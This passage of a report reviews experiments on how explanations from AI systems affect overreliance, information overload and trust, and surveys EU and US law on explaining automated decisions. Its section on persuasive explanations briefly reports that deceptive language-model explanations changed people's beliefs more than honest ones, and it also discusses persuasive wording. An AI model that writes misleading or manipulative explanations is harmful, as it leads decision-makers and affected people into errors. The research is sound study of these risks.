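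Other trials with specialists have been more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations did not make 116 clinicians significantly more accurate than AI predictions alone did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations did improve the accuracy of 76 dermatologists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance. These results are all averages, so they may hide an increase in errors on cases where the AI was wrong.

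The effect of explanations seems to depend on the reader's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people with explanations deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Giving explanations to a hospital's most junior staff may therefore improve decisions most when the AI is right and worsen them most when it is wrong.

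### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory about effort with mazes. Across five studies, 731 online participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

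The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking an answer, so the path saves hardly any work. A large maze is slow to solve, but people can check the answer quickly by following the highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall.

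The format of the explanation also affected overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but took more effort to follow, and people who saw them overrelied on the AI as much as people who got no explanation. When the path instead turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which supports the idea that people check more when a correct answer is worth more to them.

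A person can check a path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall. A heat map of an X-ray doesn't allow a similar check, because the model can highlight the correct part of the lung and still name the wrong disease. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP give users only a rough understanding of an output and don't necessarily show whether it is right. In their maze tasks, by contrast, the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible fault.

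The researchers were unsure whether the results would hold when a mistake has serious consequences. Higher stakes could encourage people to check, as the larger bonus did. But a doctor who spends longer on one patient has less time for the next, and higher stakes don't help if the explanation offers nothing to check. The closest medical equivalent to the highlighted path might be an explanation that cites a laboratory result the doctor can look up and that settles the diagnosis, but few diagnoses are that simple.

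### What an explanation adds to the answer

When people do better with an AI system that explains its answers, the improvement may come entirely from seeing the answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of answers and explanations by showing the answer first. In the study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heat map. They could change their answer at each stage.

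| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In the experiment, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only increased their confidence. In practice, misplaced confidence could do further harm, for example by leading a doctor to skip a second test.

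The researchers found a very different pattern when they gave 80 other people LSAT questions. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and each participant saw one of four kinds of support.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
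| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question's wording, while a description in words is hard to match to a visual pattern. Still, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, and each group had only 20 people. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, where they had not significantly improved accuracy either. The quality of the explanation may therefore matter as much as the type of task.

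### Persuasive reasons from language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied how such reasons affect decisions by asking 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three-quarters of them also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had told it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

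None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. But people followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only predictions. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions down but had less effect on reliance, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. A provider can therefore increase overreliance with a neutral explanation, even without intending to persuade.

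The researchers expect newer models to have similar effects because the explanations they write have similar features, but they did not test those explanations on people. They also studied only explanations that supported the AI's actual prediction. They cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

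An explanation can also contain its own factual errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a notable number of errors. A physician persuaded by an incorrect explanation may record it along with the diagnosis, and the next doctor may rely on both.

### Showing the evidence

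An AI system can show the documents behind its answer as well as give reasons for it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

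In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when given reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when given reasons for the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence in front of them. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much having it helped. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing to "do more research", which isn't always possible in an emergency ward.

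Written reasons made people check less thoroughly. Among those who saw them, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw none. Still, almost everyone opened at least some. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably makes checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the maze.

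Evidence that only appears to support an answer can mislead readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers.

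The tool raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers only cases where either the physician's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
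| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The model was right more often when its sources seemed to support its answer, so physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians abandoned a right one. The bottom row has only 48 cases, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to think the source supported it, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

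### Reliance in everyday work

The clinical experiments used written cases, stored images or exam questions, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Evidence from routine use mostly concerns AI assistance in general rather than explanations in particular. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after routinely working with it. Doctors who lose this ability will have more trouble recognising a wrong output, however well the system explains it, but the study doesn't show that explanations themselves reduce skill.

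Everyday work also lacks the quick feedback that many experiments provide. In the studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned after each case whether they had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can use feedback to judge how far to rely on a language model. It also found that participants were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. According to the paper, people without timely feedback may keep relying on a model that is consistently wrong. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Overreliance in lending could therefore last longer than in experiments with instant feedback.

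### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They may have to record their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice or consider why it could be wrong. In a 2021 trial by Buçinca and colleagues, as described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

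In the loan example, suppose the bank makes officers decide before they see the recommendation and its explanation. They now follow 8 wrong recommendations instead of 14, but reject 10 right ones instead of 4, so they still make 82 correct decisions out of 100. If this adds four minutes to each case, the 100 cases take more than six and a half extra hours of staff time with no fewer errors. That may be worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one, such as in a hospital where it would mean sending home a patient who needs treatment.

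People often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Staff who feel this way may click through the extra steps without thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing measures can make automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who see too many warnings.

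The measures don't always work in professional settings either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, three measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental tasks. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Deciding first may have prevented some errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first.

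An approach that takes less effort is to have people decide only the cases where the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in a second puzzle experiment would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. But nobody would check the AI's confident mistakes, and a biased model like the one that linked age to pneumonia might be confident about every patient over 80.

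*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI did not eliminate automation bias among people who used language models for diagnosis.

### Where explanations help people catch errors

Explanations have the best record in tasks where the reader can verify the answer using the explanation and the material on the screen. Examples include large mazes and some logic questions, and possibly fact-checking when the source documents are easy to open. In high-stakes work, the closest tasks are questions about records. If an AI system reports that a contract lacks a required clause or that an applicant's payslips don't add up, it can point to the page, and the reader can confirm the finding faster than by searching the whole file.

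Errors are harder to catch in medical images because the explanation leaves the reader to judge whether the output is right. Explanations sometimes make specialists more accurate, but heat maps did not reliably stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. A hospital therefore can't rely on explanations to protect against the model's errors. It needs to test its own staff on cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately.

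Predictions about the future are the hardest to check, because nobody can confirm on the day of the decision that a borrower will default or that a defendant will reoffend. In the closest experiment to this situation, by Marusich and colleagues, people predicted incomes and exam results, and explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. An explanation can still help a loan officer notice and correct a wrong income or an outdated address in the model's inputs, but the model can be wrong about the applicant even when its inputs are correct.

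Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. A deployer therefore has little basis for assuming that an explanation will make its staff more careful.

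## Information overload

A loan officer may not notice that an AI's recommendation is bad if the explanation contains too much information, even if all of it is true. Psychologists call the mental effort a task demands its cognitive load. Some of this effort comes from the decision itself, and the rest, which *Transforming clinical reasoning* calls extraneous load, comes from irrelevant or badly presented information. Information overload occurs when people get more information than they can process in the time they have, so adding more makes their decisions worse.

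Someone who spends two minutes on a file has 40 seconds for each input if there are three inputs, but only three seconds for each if there are 40. Skimming the longer list is reasonable, but it makes an unusual value easy to miss. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, names time pressure as a main cause of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It also cites evidence that high extraneous cognitive load increases reliance on AI. An explanation can therefore lead to overreliance by tiring its readers, even if it doesn't persuade them.

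### Different kinds of excess

An explanation may have too many inputs, too complicated a rule or too much text. A worker may also get too many explanations in a day. Each problem can occur without the others. The loan formula has three inputs and a simple rule, but a bank could spend three pages describing it. A decision tree with the same three inputs could have 50 branches. A nurse who gets 300 one-sentence explanations in a shift will probably stop reading them, and shortening each sentence would barely help.

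Asking people how much explanation they want is a poor way to decide how much to give them. In *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), a study of health apps, 72.8% of users preferred more detailed explanations. But *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites research in which people tended to accept any explanation they were offered, whether or not they needed it.

### The house-price experiments

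In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked online workers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same price from the model. Some saw a "clear" model, which displayed the weight of each input, and others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

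The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information to work this out, but in the first experiment their estimates stayed closer to the bad price than those of people who saw the black-box model.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Were people with the clear model worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
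| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message drawing attention to the unusual number of bathrooms removed the difference. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's price before they saw it. Those with the clear two-input model guessed more accurately, so they started from a higher number for the unusual apartment. But anchoring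 can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out this step and, without the warning, the clear model still made people worse at correcting the price.

"Overload" may be too strong a word, since two weights were enough to produce the effect. Better evidence that the number of weights matters comes from the ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, where people who saw all eight weights made less accurate estimates than the other groups that had a model, though this analysis was unplanned. The participants were also laypeople paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so loan officers might read the weights more carefully.

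The clear two-input model did help people predict what it would do, so anyone who has to anticipate a model's behaviour, such as a developer looking for faults, may still want to see the weights.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers. To keep prior knowledge from influencing the results, they invented aliens with unfamiliar food preferences and illnesses. Participants used a list of if-then rules to work out what a system would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would alter the result.

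The researchers varied one kind of complexity at a time. The table shows roughly how much longer people took to answer correctly, calculated from the study's estimates for each added item.

| Change | Extra time |
| --- | --- |
| From 2 rules to 10 | 8–9 seconds |
| From 2 items to 5 in each rule's outcome | 5–7 seconds |
| From 1 new concept to 5 | 24 seconds |
| Conditions repeated in 5 rules instead of 2 | 3–6 seconds, not statistically significant |

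New concepts slowed readers the most. Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was defined under its own name than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied. A bank that defines a "stable applicant" as someone with three years in the job and no missed payments may do better to state those conditions in the refusal letter than to use the term and define it elsewhere.

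None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. A worker who reads 100 explanations a day would need another 40 minutes for the four extra concepts. If the employer doesn't allow that time, accuracy may fall, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also excluded most of their 900 recruits, largely for failing the practice questions, and ordinary readers may struggle more than the 367 who remained.

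The type of question also mattered in the experiment on length. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether changing one fact would alter the result than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant faces the first question when deciding what to change, and a counterfactual explanation gives them the answer.

### Can people follow only seven rules?

The often repeated claim that people can follow only about seven rules goes back to the psychologist George Miller. As Lage and colleagues recount, Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. His claim was about what people can keep in mind, such as a phone number they are about to dial, but a reader doesn't have to memorise rules printed on a page.

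An item in Miller's sense can also be a group of smaller items. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine separate letters but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A rule with four conditions might be four items to a new loan officer and one to an experienced colleague, so Miller's number does not translate into a fixed number of rules.

In the experiment with aliens, people answered about as accurately with ten rules as with two, which shows no limit at seven. However, they could scan for the rule that applied and ignore the rest, so the result is weak evidence of how people would handle ten rules that all affect the same decision. When people had to use every concept on the page, they never had more than five.

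Miller's limit matters more when people have to work from memory, for example when a nurse applies a scorecard without a printed copy. It may also matter if a letter makes applicants compare numbers on different pages. It does not justify the general claim that people can understand a model with seven rules but not one with eight.

### Long explanations from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length alone makes an answer more convincing. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. For GPT-3.5's answers, the longest explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

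Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, where 0.5 is guessing.

Wording also had a strong effect. People were less confident when an explanation opened with "I am not sure". In a simulation based on the same data, matching this wording to the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth. It did not improve the answers they chose themselves, because most didn't know the subjects well enough to find better ones.

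In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages in the last column follow from their published accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
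| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, compared with showing the answer alone. These results are more favorable to traces than their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Only showing arguments for and against the answer clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and this gives the reader more to consider than a one-sided argument does. With 25 people per group, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

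Other recent evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues studied income and exam predictions and found no sign that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report that adding written explanations to energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, but the readers in the study were language models. The result is a reason to run the experiment on people, but it can't replace that experiment.

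### The same content in a different layout

A better layout can make a long explanation easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to find any errors. Some students saw plain text, while others could move through the same reasoning with highlighted text, code or a diagram, next to a summary of the problem.

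| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90% in the first column. The second column is better evidence because a student couldn't find the wrong step just by assuming that every solution had one. The new formats differed from plain text in several ways, so the study can't show whether the colours, the summary or the controls helped most.

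Layout also affects how hard reading feels. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, people reported less mental load when reading structured explanations than unstructured text. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes an experiment in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease. Decision trees were the least demanding format and flowcharts the most. The researchers detected no difference in diagnostic accuracy, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

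### How the amount of explanation affects trust

The amount of explanation can also change whether people accept a decision about themselves. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners on an online course. Other learners graded their essays, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this plus the original grades and the adjustments. All the learners then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6.

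| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Also the procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Also the original grades and adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners disappointed with their result trusted the grading system most when they were told the procedure but not shown the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the grades either confused learners or drew their attention back to a result they thought was unfair. Learners who saw the grades got a different kind of information as well as more of it, so the amount may not be what lowered their trust.

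Losing trust after seeing more information isn't always a mistake. A learner who sees that one grader gave a much lower mark than the others may have good grounds for a complaint. A bank that used this loss of trust to justify hiding an applicant's figures might gain trust by withholding what the applicant needs to find an error.

### Many explanations in one working day

Most experiments give people no more than a few dozen cases, while staff may handle that many every day for years. A loan officer with 100 files to review in eight hours has just under five minutes for each. If every file comes with an explanation that takes a minute to read, reading them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. If the software explained only the five most unusual files, the reading would take five minutes, but the officer would get no help with errors in files that the software classified as routine.

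Hospital alerts often lead to no action. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 providers, including doctors, evaluated 362 alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers reported that an alert had changed a patient's care. Some alerts may have been correct but given staff no new information. Staff may also start to ignore alerts that are repetitive or badly timed.

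Explanations can add to a heavy workload. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of systems that predict which antibiotics will work, argues that busy clinicians may skip SHAP outputs that cover thousands of genetic features, or look only for features that confirm what they already think. The review did not measure this. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) measured stress during a breast cancer task. Stress was higher at every level of explanation than with none, but the increase was statistically significant only when the system showed the tumour's location with probability estimates.

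Staff don't always need the same amount of explanation. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse thought that a suggestion to move a patient to another bed needed less explanation than a difficult pneumonia diagnosis. Another said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

### One refusal letter in three lengths

Cutting an explanation too far is just as risky. Suppose the refused applicant in the loan example never missed a payment, and the one on record is a clerical error. Without it, the bank would approve the loan. The bank could send any of these letters:

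- **Too short:** "We cannot offer you a loan because your income is too low."
- **Sufficient:** "We refused your application because our records show one missed payment, on 14 March. Without it, we would have approved the loan. If the record is wrong, please contact us. We would also have approved the loan with a monthly income of 5,000 or another sixteen months in your job."
- **Too long:** "We considered the following 40 items. 1. Preferred contact method: email. 2. Years at current address: 6. …" The missed payment is item 31.

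The first letter is true but leaves out the deciding factor, so the applicant may look for better pay when a phone call would have fixed the problem. The third letter includes the missed payment, but only three of its 40 items affected the score, and nothing marks which three. An applicant who stops reading at item 20 is no better off than one who got the first letter.

The second letter is the best of the three. It tells the applicant what to check and what else would have worked, and it leaves out the formula, the weights and the average applicant. The letters can't be judged by length alone, since a four-sentence letter about income would be no more useful than the first one.

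### Hiding a reason in a long list

Martens and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank that sends a refused applicant a SHAP explanation with the 100 most important features, when $200 more income would have been enough for approval. A bank might do this out of caution or because its software prints everything by default. But a bank could also do it to hide something. If its model relied on postcode in a way that disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the bank could put postcode at line 27 and truthfully say it had disclosed it.

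A letter that buries the main reason in a long list of inputs is harder to challenge than one that leaves it out. An auditor who compared the letter with the model would find every input present and every value correct. The auditor would also have to check whether the order and emphasis of the list reflect what affected the decision, and whether ordinary readers can find the main reason. Ranking the list by SHAP value would not remove the need for these checks, because an input whose change would reverse the decision could still rank far below others that the applicant can't change.

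### Layered explanations

A layered explanation, also called progressive disclosure, starts with a short reason and lets people open more detail. For example, a letter to an applicant could give a sufficient reason on the first page, the points for each input on the second and the full list on the third. The applicant could learn the reason without reading the list, and an adviser or regulator could still check the list.

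Much of the support for this design is indirect. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested a program that estimated how positive people's writing was. One version showed only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect. The 100 participants expected the more detailed version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Some comments suggested that the coloured words were distracting. Springer and Whittaker proposed layering because of these findings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise suggested hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, but left this for others to test.

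People don't always open the next layer. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a study of a tutoring program, 24 students opened explanations for three-quarters of the hints they received, but visited deeper pages less often. A later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), asked nine people why they had never opened the explanations. Four saw no need for them, which may have been a sensible choice, and two didn't want to be distracted. The other three hadn't noticed the button, so they hadn't decided against opening the explanations.

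Most of the risk therefore lies in the first layer. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found through interviews and observations that tired workers often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. If the bank's first layer mentions only income, many applicants will never read about the missed payment, and the layered version will fail them in the same way as the letter that was too short. A provider that wants to hide a reason can put it on the third page and still claim that it was available to everyone.

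The first layer should therefore contain any reason that would reverse the decision by itself, or the most relevant few if there are many, and tell people how to correct a mistake. The weights and the comparison with the average applicant can go in the second. Kizilcec's results suggest also varying how much explanation people see first, because the amount made little difference to learners who got the grade they expected. An approved applicant may need only the decision, while a refused one should get the reasons without having to click. The bank can test the first layer by showing it to people who know that the missed payment is an error and counting how many would ask for a correction.

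## What the law requires and how it affects these risks

People in the European Union can demand an explanation of many automated decisions, and lenders in the United States must give specific reasons for refusing credit. These laws rule out some bad explanations, but a lender can comply and still send a refusal letter that misleads the applicant.

### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the company must provide concisely and in plain language. In most cases they can also contest the decision and have a human review it.

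The leading judgment on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given some of her socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

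An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed much more: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated under the same rule, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, might be enough.

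The words "actually applied" limit the risk that an explanation describes something other than the deployed model. Taken literally, they exclude reasons from last year's formula, and probably reasons from a surrogate that uses different inputs. The requirement for a concise answer limits information overload, but it makes omissions easier to defend. The bank in the loan example could give the refused applicant a short, true and clear answer, that an income of 5,000 would have been enough, without mentioning the missed payment.

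The GDPR partly makes up for this by letting people request a copy of their data. The applicant could find the missed payment there and have it corrected if it is an error. But they would have to think to ask for the copy, and they wouldn't learn from it that the missed payment decided the case. Dishonest applicants could also use a counterfactual to game the decision, although keeping rules secret often doesn't prevent gaming.

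Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. According to a summary of the judgment on datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, companies can't use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse. A data protection authority or a court has to weigh the interests in each case. This lets someone independent examine a secret formula without revealing it to competitors, but CK would have to trust the examiner's conclusion.

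The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose loan officers really decide for themselves may still fall outside the rule. Banks therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer, even though the experiments on overreliance suggest that a reviewer may follow the software's wrong recommendations.

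### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing credit, selecting job applicants and helping the police. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In July, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

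| AI Act provision | Main requirement | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026, but with little certain effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for uses such as credit and hiring | Make outputs interpretable and have people oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
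| The same articles, for AI in products such as medical devices | As above | 2 August 2028 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the chatbot rule already applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Under this rule, loan applicants learn that they are talking to a machine, but not why it refused them a loan.

Article 86 is more useful to the applicant because it requires the deployer to explain both the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). An accurate explanation of the model's score would not be enough if a loan officer or a business rule had decided the case. But the deployer still decides which elements are the "main" ones, so the right does little to stop a bank from choosing the reasons that suit it.

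It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a refused applicant is safer relying on the GDPR. Even afterwards, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect.

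The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore delay its new duties by keeping its old model. If that model retrains itself on new data, someone will have to decide whether its design has changed, and financial supervisors have not settled that question for their own rules either.

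Articles 13 and 14 require the system's output to be clear enough for its users to interpret, and whoever oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. These duties are meant to reduce overreliance, but they could increase it if a bank tries to comply by adding an explanation to every recommendation without testing whether staff catch the system's errors.

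The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank can comply by running a course, even if its loan officers cannot read a SHAP chart afterwards.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

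The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants why, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days to send either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can request them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. Someone refused by a US lender therefore learns of their right to the reasons without having to know the law, whereas CK had to ask.

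Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The interpretation sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Following this advice prevents the 40-item letter, though it can also exclude a fifth factor that would have reversed the decision.

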